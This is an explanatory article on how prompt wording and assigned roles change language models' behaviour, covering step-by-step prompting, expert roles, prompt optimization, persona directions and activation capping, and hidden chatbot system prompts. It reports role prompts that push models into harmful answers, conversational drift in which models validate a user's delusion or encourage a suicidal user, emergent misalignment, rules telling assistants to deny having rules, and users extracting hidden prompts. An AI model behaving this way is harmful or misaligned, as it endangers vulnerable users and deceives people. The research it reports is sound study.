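Using a model as a judge adds another prompt that someone has to word. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study, examines differences between these prompts, such as whether they call the model an expert evaluator or simply tell it to compare. The wording is less of a concern for Hua and colleagues, because their judge had the correct answer and only had to recognize it. When they used a different model as the judge, the scores hardly changed.

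The wording of answer options also affects a model's score on multiple-choice questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so some of the apparent difference in knowledge came from how the options were phrased.

Paraphrasing a prompt can leave a recent model's average behaviour unchanged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied dilemmas in which a model can put a living subject before an object, such as a spaniel in a waterproof coat and a watercolour, both out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 prompts, and 262 remained after two judges removed faulty rewrites. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the subject first. The experiment tested one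 kind of choice with carefully checked paraphrases, so it provides no evidence about layout or example order.

### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known prompting advice, to add "Let's think step by step" after a question, comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. When they added this line, the model wrote out its reasoning. They then put the reasoning back into the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program took the first number in the model's reply. Reynolds and McDonell had used a similar line a year earlier, but on single examples.

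The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a post-trained version of GPT-3, on some of the 12 datasets. Each figure comes from one run without random sampling.

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems with several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
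| Easy one-equation problems (SingleEq) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense multiple choice (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The phrase helped on problems with several steps and did little or nothing on others, as one would expect if it works by getting the model to write out intermediate results. Eight worked examples with reasoning did better, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, but someone has to write them for each kind of task.

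The baseline was also sensitive to wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% when it answered directly after one phrase and 54.3% after the plainer "The answer is". Step-by-step reasoning scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases. A researcher who had tried only the first phrase would have reported a gain of 42 points, nearly all of it due to a badly worded baseline prompt. The arithmetic gains remain with the plainer phrase, which raised the direct MultiArith score only to 22.7%.

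By 2024 the advice was less dependable. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added the phrase to questions that asked GPT-4 to rate social situations. GPT-4 sometimes wrote no reasoning, or gave its rating before its reasons. When the prompt required reasons first, GPT-4 gave them first, but its ratings matched people's ratings less well than with no reasoning.

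Developers then trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, partly through reinforcement learning, to write a chain of reasoning before every answer, as *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes. DeepSeek's V3, which isn't classed as a reasoning model, also tends to write out its steps without being asked. Such models would reason step by step without the phrase, so there is little reason to expect adding it to produce a jump like the one in 2022. The prompt for testing R1 in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) still opens with "Please reason step by step", though this may just be habit.

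It would also be hard to credit "Let's think step by step" with any gain in models trained to reason. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave 12 different role descriptions to two models trained on R1's outputs. Every role raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, even when it was unrelated to the subject. They think any long, structured context triggers the reasoning the models practised in training. If that is right, a fair test of the phrase on such a model would need a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length.

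### Expert roles

Telling a model that it is an expert had uneven results even with base models, as with Reynolds and McDonell's "masterful French translator". The worked example of careless writers and experts suggests why this advice should help less after post-training. In that example, the cue nearly doubled the chance of a right answer because the expert started with little weight. If post-training has already raised the expert's weight to 0.95, the chance of a right answer is 0.87 without the cue and only 0.90 with it.

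Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested on a large scale whether giving a model a role makes its answers more accurate. A later revision of the paper covers nine open, post-trained models, including Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Each model answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to medicine, with no role and with each of 162 roles, such as a lawyer, a mother or an AI assistant. No role significantly improved accuracy. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than other roles.

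Choosing the best role separately for each question did raise accuracy a lot, but this requires knowing the right answer in advance, and chance alone would produce much of the gain. If each role had a 1% chance of getting a hard question right by luck, at least one of 162 roles would do so 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to pick the best role beforehand, but these often did no better than picking a role at random.

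General praise seems to do equally little. The standard system prompt for GPQA calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". Meincke and colleagues removed that line and found no noticeable effect on average accuracy, although individual questions may have changed. The instruction on how to format the answer mattered more. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. The share answered correctly more than half the time didn't change significantly, so the instruction made answers more consistent without making the models more knowledgeable.

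Some studies report better results for expert roles. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often helped or did no harm, and only occasionally lowered scores. It also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently made even the largest models perform worse. Studies probably disagree partly because they test different tasks, and a role affects how a model writes more reliably than what it knows.

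Hu and colleagues measured those effects separately. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Zheng's questions came from, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which another model graded out of ten, long descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. On one benchmark, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

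In one of their examples, the gain consists of a more polished format and tone. The model was asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a role, it wrote two plain sentences and got 7 out of 10. With a writing role, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points for comment, and got 9. The second email may well be more useful, but it draws on no additional expertise. A grader biased toward tidy formatting would also score it higher.

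Roles also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) assigned 162 personas to seven models and asked questions about facts, beliefs and values. To account for ordinary prompt sensitivity, they compared the results with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On every model and dataset, answers varied more between personas than between the paraphrases. Assigning a role is therefore a reasonable way to get a particular tone or viewpoint, but not to make answers more factually accurate.

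### Searching for prompts by machine

If nobody can predict which wording will work, a program can test many. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a language model writes the candidate instructions. Suppose a company wants to sort complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "other". The program shows a model a few complaints with their correct labels and prompts it for an instruction that would have produced those labels. It collects perhaps 50 instructions, tests each on other labelled complaints, and keeps the most accurate one. It can also have the model write variations on the best few and test those.

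The prompts found by the search matched or beat instructions written by people on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another. The search also found phrases that worked better than "Let's think step by step".

This early method only compared the scores of different instructions. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that also uses the reasons for failure. It runs the current prompt on some examples, then gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning and any results from software tools. The model writes a diagnosis in ordinary language, such as that the prompt doesn't cover complaints about two problems, and proposes a revision. The program tests the revision before keeping it.

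GEPA keeps a group of prompts, called a Pareto front, that are each best at something, instead of continuing only from the prompt with the best average. A prompt that solves 55% of the examples can stay in the group alongside one that solves 70% if it solves two examples that the other doesn't, and a later revision can combine the strengths of both. *GEPA* reports beating the previous leading prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, by more than 10%, including a 12-point gain on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. GEPA also outperformed a reinforcement-learning method that used 24,000 sampled attempts to change the network itself.

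The search can fit a prompt too closely to its test questions. If 100 prompts would all score 70% in the long run and each is tested on 50 questions, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score around 85%, and the program will select it although it is no better than the rest. In practice, prompts tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect. The remedy is to test the winner once on questions not used in the search.

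A prompt can also overfit to one particular model, and testing it on fresh questions doesn't protect against that. Good orders and formats carried over poorly in the earlier experiments, so a phrase that wins a search on one model may work because of a quirk of that model. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defines prompt engineering as optimization for a specific model, task and dataset, in contrast to research that uses prompts to test general claims. GEPA's diagnoses might carry over better than a phrase that works for unknown reasons, because a prompt that lacks a rule about complaints with two problems would lack it for any model.

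People can still help improve prompts. In a case study from *The Prompt Report* (2024), the most successful approach combined automated search with revision by a person. One case doesn't show how often this combination works best, and the models that propose revisions have improved a good deal since then.

### Why advice expires

The clearest way to test whether a prompt lasts is to run it unchanged on successive models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) does this with two published methods for judging how well a passage answers a search query. UMBRELA has the model grade the passage directly from 0 to 3. EXAM has it rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the topic, then converts the results into a grade. The table shows how often each method's grade exactly matched a human assessor's on queries from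 2019.

| Change of model | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48.3% to 46.7% | 49.8% to 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Llama 3-8B to Llama 3.1-8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

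The same upgrade could improve results with one prompt and make them much worse with the other. Random variation doesn't explain this, since the standard deviation was below 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times. A better average could also hide new errors. With UMBRELA, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was a better judge overall than its predecessor, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly.

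A drop in exact matches doesn't necessarily mean a new model is less capable. With UMBRELA, GPT-5 mini matched the human grade 20 points less often than GPT-4o mini, but the correlation between model and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. GPT-5 mini still put passages in roughly the same order and seems to have used the scale differently. This resembles the film-review prompts, where the model could separate the reviews but switched answers at the wrong point. Yu and colleagues found that some errors came from applying the criteria too strictly, so a prompt tuned to a lenient model can easily be too demanding for one that follows instructions literally.

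New post-training is a likely cause of such changes, because it determines how a model interprets instructions. But comparing successive models can't isolate its effect, since they also differ in pretraining and sometimes in size.

Some prompts stop working even though the model appears unchanged. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software, warns that providers don't always publish what changed when they update the models they host, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months. The guide includes no measurements, but such an update might explain why Reynolds and McDonell couldn't reproduce OpenAI's translation score.

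Other advice becomes unnecessary, though not wrong, because it worked and developers trained models to behave as though the prompt were already there. Once step-by-step reasoning had proved useful, developers trained models to do it by default. Context distillation did the same for Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations.

Companies with many prompts have to retest them all when they switch to a new model. The database company Tursio describes its procedure in *Prompt Migration* (2025). It runs a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until all the tests pass. It then checks its customers' usual workload and turns any failure into a new test. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

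## Measurements of how far a prompt can change a trained assistant

Tests like Tursio's check whether a prompt still produces the right output, but they don't measure how much the prompt changes the post-trained assistant. Researchers have studied that change in cases where a prompt assigns a role, by looking for the role in the network's internal activations and by comparing the model's behavior with and without the role.

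A prompt that assigns a role can greatly change a trained assistant's behaviour. In one experiment from *The Assistant Axis*, three post-trained models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of harmful questions when they had no role. When the prompt told them to play someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, the share rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%.

### Turning a character into a direction

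As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a model answers a set of questions as a pirate and then answers them again as itself, and the average activations differ between the two sets of answers. The arrow from the model's own average to the pirate average is a direction for "pirate", and the position of a new answer's activations along it measures how pirate-like the model's internal state is.

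*The Assistant Axis* applies this idea to 275 roles in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), none of which is a frontier model. For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that a judge model rated as out of character and averaged the activations at a middle layer over the rest.

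The direction along which the roles varied most was much the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as ghost, bard and leviathan were at the other. The models' default answers fell almost at the reviewer's end. On the next nine directions, they were much nearer the middle.

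This suggested a simple definition of an "Assistant Axis":

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it played fully. An answer's projection onto $v$ measures how close the model is to its default character.

A direction can separate two sets of answers without affecting what the model writes. To test this, the researchers added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models played 50 roles close to the default. In one example, they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it said it was "C-17" and prayed to the god of the code.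 Steering toward the assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers in the harmful roles.

The axis has a real effect, but it captures only part of what happens in the model. The directions that distinguish roles account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The axis also depends on the list of roles, which the researchers drew up with a language model's help and consider incomplete.

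Chen and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 to find what they called persona vectors. They started from descriptions of single traits, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors produced the corresponding trait, and system prompts, examples in the prompt and further training all shifted the model along the same vectors. This is evidence that prompting and training can change a character through the same internal mechanism. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to detect unwanted changes during training and proposed a way to prevent them.

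A persona vector measures one trait that the researcher chose in advance, while the Assistant Axis measures distance from the default assistant in any direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all 275 prompted roles, a reply's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. Someone monitoring a chatbot could use the axis to detect that it had left its usual character, but would need something like persona vectors to identify which traits it had taken on.

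### Drift over a conversation

A model can also leave its default character without being assigned a role. The researchers had frontier models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three models, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They drifted well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them on whether AI is conscious. This happened in all three models, whichever frontier model played the user.

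In one conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama promised closeness to a distressed user, then later missed signs of suicidal intent and encouraged the user to leave the world behind. These cases don't show how often such replies occur, and simulated users may push harder or more consistently than real ones.

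The drift seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. These figures are hard to interpret because messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the latest one also contains a good deal of information about the earlier ones.

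One case counts against the Waluigi effect, the idea that a bad character stays once it has appeared. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and at first it consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and advice, and Qwen's activations returned to their normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the runs.

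### Activation capping

The researchers also tried to stop the drift by setting a floor on how far the activations could move from the assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations $h$ at a layer as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, \, 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection onto the axis, and $\tau$ is the floor. If $v$ has length 1, the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds $3v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is above 5, nothing changes. The researchers applied this at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor at roughly the default assistant's average position.

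*The Assistant Axis* reports that capping reduced harmful answers under the harmful roles by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A summary of the work, *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, reports reductions closer to half, from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. The summary also reports small gains on some benchmarks, such as from 81% to 83% for Qwen on school mathematics problems.

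Even by the better figure, a large share of the harmful answers remained. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. When they replayed the conversation with the inside-information broker, the capped Qwen still took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can therefore keep much of a character's manner and still stay within the assistant's limits.

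### Whether a role changes what the model treats as true

A model told to be Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model's internal representation of the facts changes too. They trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They scaled its output so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1.

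The experiment used ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. Each character had a set of false statements that the character would have believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and a set of false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

With a detailed system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity in every test, but the character's false beliefs moved little towards "true" on the probe. Even after the researchers trained the model on 300 answers in character, those beliefs moved up by only 0.05, and the model defended them only 14.2% of the time when someone questioned them.

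The role did affect the activations somewhat. With each of the 15 system prompts, the probe gave higher truth scores to false statements the character would have believed than to false statements the character would have rejected. The network seems to represent which claims the character would believe while still representing the false ones as false.

More intensive training had a larger effect. One method trained the model on a written account of the character's values and on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the model's belief in the false statements by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious more generally. That shift was measured on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough.

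Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their results are still the clearest evidence that a prompted role is shallow, but they don't show that there is another character behind the prompted Aristotle. A novelist who writes Aristotle well still knows about the solar system, and a simulator that portrays many characters would also need a record of the facts separate from what any one of them believes.

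### Characters who have to make choices

Role-play benchmarks mostly test whether a model's text sounds like the character. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) points out that a model could pass such a test by writing eloquent Victorian prose, even if it put meat in a vegetarian's shopping basket. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the choices models made when acting out the second half of a story.

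The researchers took 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts and cut each off a little past the middle. Each main character got a card listing traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. One of six models then played all the main characters, while other models ran the world around them. Whenever a character faced a consequential choice, the researchers reran that moment with the card cut down to the character's name, location and factual memories.

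A judge model labelled each action by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, such as by force, theft or deception. It also decided, without seeing the action, which labels the card supported. Of the 3,846 decisions, the table covers the 2,824 made by characters who had passed regular interviews about their identity.

| Model | Action fits the card | Action without the card also fits it | Card changed the action to one that fits | Crossed a line when the card called for it |
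|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% | 79% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% | 87% |

The card clearly changed the action to a suitable one in fewer than one decision in five. The models would usually have acted within the character's range without it (second column), so the first column alone overstates how closely they follow their characters.

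The model also didn't always act on a character's values, even when it could state them. One character's card put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But she backed down at a moment that called for force, as the model did without the card. Across characters, interview scores had almost no relation to how often the card changed the model's choices.

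The replays tended to stall. Of the 40 original stories, 39 resolved their central conflict, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but all six models' replays ended before she accepted or refused.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, but the model limits how far the character will go. The evidence that models generally lean towards caution is moderate. Without the card, they chose a weaker action than it called for in about one in six decisions and a stronger one in about one in ten. When the card called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time with the card and 66% without it, so their default behaviour was not very cautious.

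The experiment probably understates the card's influence, because removing the card at one moment leaves all the earlier events, which the model wrote with the card in place. The stalled endings may also have causes besides the models' caution. Nothing in the simulation steered the story towards an ending, as an author would. The same model ran the world in every replay, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a different one would have produced more resolutions.

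In GPT-5.5's replays without cards, interview answers moved further from the original character as the story went on. With the cards, interview scores stayed high throughout. By contrast, Li and colleagues, cited in *The Assistant Axis*, had earlier found that characters set by a system prompt fade within a few turns as the model pays less attention to the prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulation put the full card into every prompt for its character, so the description was never far back in the context.

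### Moral answers under 100 personas

Questionnaire answers seem to change more readily than choices in a story. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 100 personas to each of 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4. As each persona, the model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists use this questionnaire to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked each question ten times, separately from the others, at a temperature of 0.1.

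The design separates the effect of changing the persona from the variation between repeated answers. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average answer of persona $p$ to question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of its repeated answers. Costa and colleagues define susceptibility $S$ and robustness $R$ as

$$S = \text{mean}_q \big[ \text{sd}_p(\mu_{pq}) \big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\text{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

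Susceptibility ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning that average answers typically differed between personas by about two-thirds of a point to a full point. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models, whose answers typically varied by 0.3 points when the question was repeated, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers varied by less than 0.01. In every model, changing the persona moved the answers at least twice as much as repeating the question.

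The change was much larger for some personas. The purity score, averaged over the models, was 1.95 with no persona, 4.40 with one persona and 1.02 with another.

Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly determines robustness, because models from the same developer had similar robustness scores, and that pretraining mainly determines susceptibility, because susceptibility varied little between developers. This evidence is indirect, since they tested no base models and models from one developer often share pretraining data as well as post-training methods. They also tested only 15 models, so they could easily have missed real differences in susceptibility between developers.

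The interviews in the story experiment showed that a model can answer moral questions as a character would without acting on those answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show how large the gap is between a model's answers and its actions.

### A selected character or an agent behind the role

These measurements bear on a disagreement about what post-training does. Marks and colleagues argue that it selects one of the base model's characters, in which case a role prompt brings out a different one. On the rival view, post-training creates an agent with tendencies of its own, and a role prompt mainly changes how that agent talks.

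Some of the best evidence for selection comes from emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This wider change did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of character who would write each example. Someone who adds security flaws unasked may well be malicious, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

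Other evidence comes from the networks' internal activations. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a classifier could detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of post-trained ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. However, the base version was given answers that the post-trained version had written, so this result shows that it could distinguish the characters but not that it could portray them equally well.

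A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues provides evidence for the rival view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message that offered one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. In one version, heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many pairs of tasks, whereas the base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance.

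Claude was writing the user's words here, so a preference that belonged only to the assistant character should have had no effect. The same model also changed the subject when asked to continue instructions for making a biological weapon, even though nothing in the text marked it as a conversation. Post-training had evidently also changed how the model writes text outside the assistant's turns.

Marks and colleagues reply that the assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model may have learned to write situations that turn out as the assistant would like. Both explanations are possible, but they make the selection account harder to refute. Stronger evidence against a hidden agent is that post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, treated the request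 as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a liar or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would mislead the user even though none of its characters is lying, and studying the assistant's personality would not reveal the problem.

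Running the same tests on base models would help distinguish these views. If a base model writing as Aristotle also keeps its representation of the facts unchanged, then shallow role-play is a general feature of simulation and not evidence that post-training created an agent. Having base models play the characters in the story experiment would also show whether post-training introduced the caution.

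Caution alone would not show that there is an agent with goals, since a habit of holding back would produce the same pattern. A better test would use stories in which the same outcome sometimes requires boldness and sometimes restraint. If the model departed from its characters in ways that consistently favoured that outcome, a goal would be a better explanation than a habit.

The answer may also change as developers use more reinforcement learning. This training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on, as it did in networks that mastered chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues list the effect of scaling it up as an open question. Their intuition is that their account predicted behaviour no less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurements. One could measure the effect by training copies of the same base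 model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and testing how well the assistant's measured traits predict its behaviour in new situations.

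## Hidden instructions in deployed products

People who use ChatGPT or Grok usually don't know what text the model has received, unlike the researchers in these experiments, who wrote the role prompts themselves. In an interview with Petillo about simulators, Robert Kralisch, an independent AI safety researcher, explains that the assistant receives about half a page of rules at the start of each chat, which the user normally doesn't see. One of these rules may tell the assistant to deny that it has any rules.

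Besides the secrecy, Kralisch worries that the hidden text may itself make misbehaviour slightly more likely. He draws on the reasoning behind the Waluigi effect, which is that strict rules suggest a character who needs them.

Deployed products offer a rough test of this idea, because companies sometimes change the hidden instructions and users notice a difference. But companies also keep changing how they train the models, and they rarely reveal enough for outsiders to tell which change caused the difference.

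### What the texts contain

The system prompts of the most popular chatbots run from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report on a May 2026 Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul. RC Trust's summary of the article, *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), reports that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an AI hobbyist from Iceland, persuaded the chatbots to reveal their instructions. The longest prompt is nearly six times as long as the fourteen conversations, taken together, that Askell and colleagues used to turn a base model into an assistant.

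Most of the instructions concern the chatbot's personality or the company's policies, according to in.gr. The programmer Simon Willison quotes many others in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. AI World, which compared prompts over time, adds one about memory. The table paraphrases a sample from all three sources.

| Subject | Product | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Grok | It is a curious AI built by xAI |
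| Tone | ChatGPT | Never use stock phrases such as "If you want" |
| Rude users | Claude | It need not apologize to someone who insults it, and can insist on kindness |
| Copyright | Claude | Never reproduce song lyrics, not even one verse |
| Permitted content | Grok | It has no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content |
| Memory | ChatGPT | Save information about the user if it is likely to change later answers |
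| Tools | Claude Code | Look up the product's documentation when the user asks what it can do |

The strongest trend AI World found was that hidden instructions were getting longer. This is partly because assistants can now use more software tools, and each tool needs instructions.

The blog post *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots* compared the prompts of five chatbots. All five stated the chatbot's identity, and four listed its tools and explained how to call them, but only two included rules against harm. The other three products may still refuse harmful requests, because post-training also teaches refusal. Companies seem to use the prompt mainly for information that training can't supply, such as a list of tools, or that changes too fast for training to keep up with.

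The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains an example of the second kind. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Opus 5's training data ended before these events, so it might have told a user who asked that the suspension never happened, as the assistant in the World Cup example named the wrong champions. Anthropic therefore put the dates in the prompt, with instructions to confirm the events and to look for newer information when search is available.

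A prompt can also create most of a product. OpenAI's study mode, released for ChatGPT in July 2025, runs on instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other education experts. Willison obtained what he believes is the full text. It describes an "approachable-yet-dynamic teacher" who should find out what the student knows, give hints instead of answers, and then check that the student can restate the idea. If the student doesn't give a grade level, the explanations should suit a tenth grader. In the terms used for base models, the prompt specifies both a character (the teacher) and a process (the teaching procedure).

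Hidden text can also appear later in a conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a feature that keeps it working until it judges that it has reached a goal. The software does this largely by inserting another prompt at the end of each turn, so the conversation may contain many instructions that the user didn't write.

### Published and extracted texts

Companies disclosed some of these instructions, and users got chatbots to reveal others. An extracted prompt is the output of a language model, so it might be a plausible invention. In May 2025 Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci the text of an alleged change to its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Grok's output was not good evidence of the change, although xAI's account of the incident turned out to be broadly similar.

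An extracted text is more credible if it explains behaviour that someone can check separately. Willison found such a case in August 2025 while using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, where developers supply their own system prompts. GPT-5 gave the current date though he had not provided it. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the same date in French. The context evidently contained another text, which his own prompt had not replaced.

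Another user had extracted what appeared to be this text, which set the model's wordiness at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the wording, but he asked GPT-5 about the setting without mentioning a number and got the answer "about 3/10". Similar wording had leaked from earlier OpenAI models. This evidence makes at least that part of the text fairly believable.

Getting the same words from several attempts is weaker evidence. The model is probably copying them, especially if the attempts differed, but a model that strongly favours one answer could also invent the same text each time.

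Even an accurate copy of a system prompt can belong to a different model. One report in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, would not reveal its instructions. Another user then obtained a text that looked like its system prompt. Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 by searching the web.

The best way to check a collected prompt is to compare it with a copy from the company. Johnson's collection includes a strange rule in Codex's prompt against mentioning goblins, and OpenAI has published the same rule. This confirms that line but not the rest of the collection.

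Published prompts reliably show what a company says it wrote, but they may leave text out. Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts with extracted versions and found that the published ones omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. In July 2025 xAI blamed an outburst by Grok on a sentence that does not appear in any version of the prompts it had published. A published prompt can therefore show that a rule existed, but a rule missing from it may still have been in use.

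### Sydney

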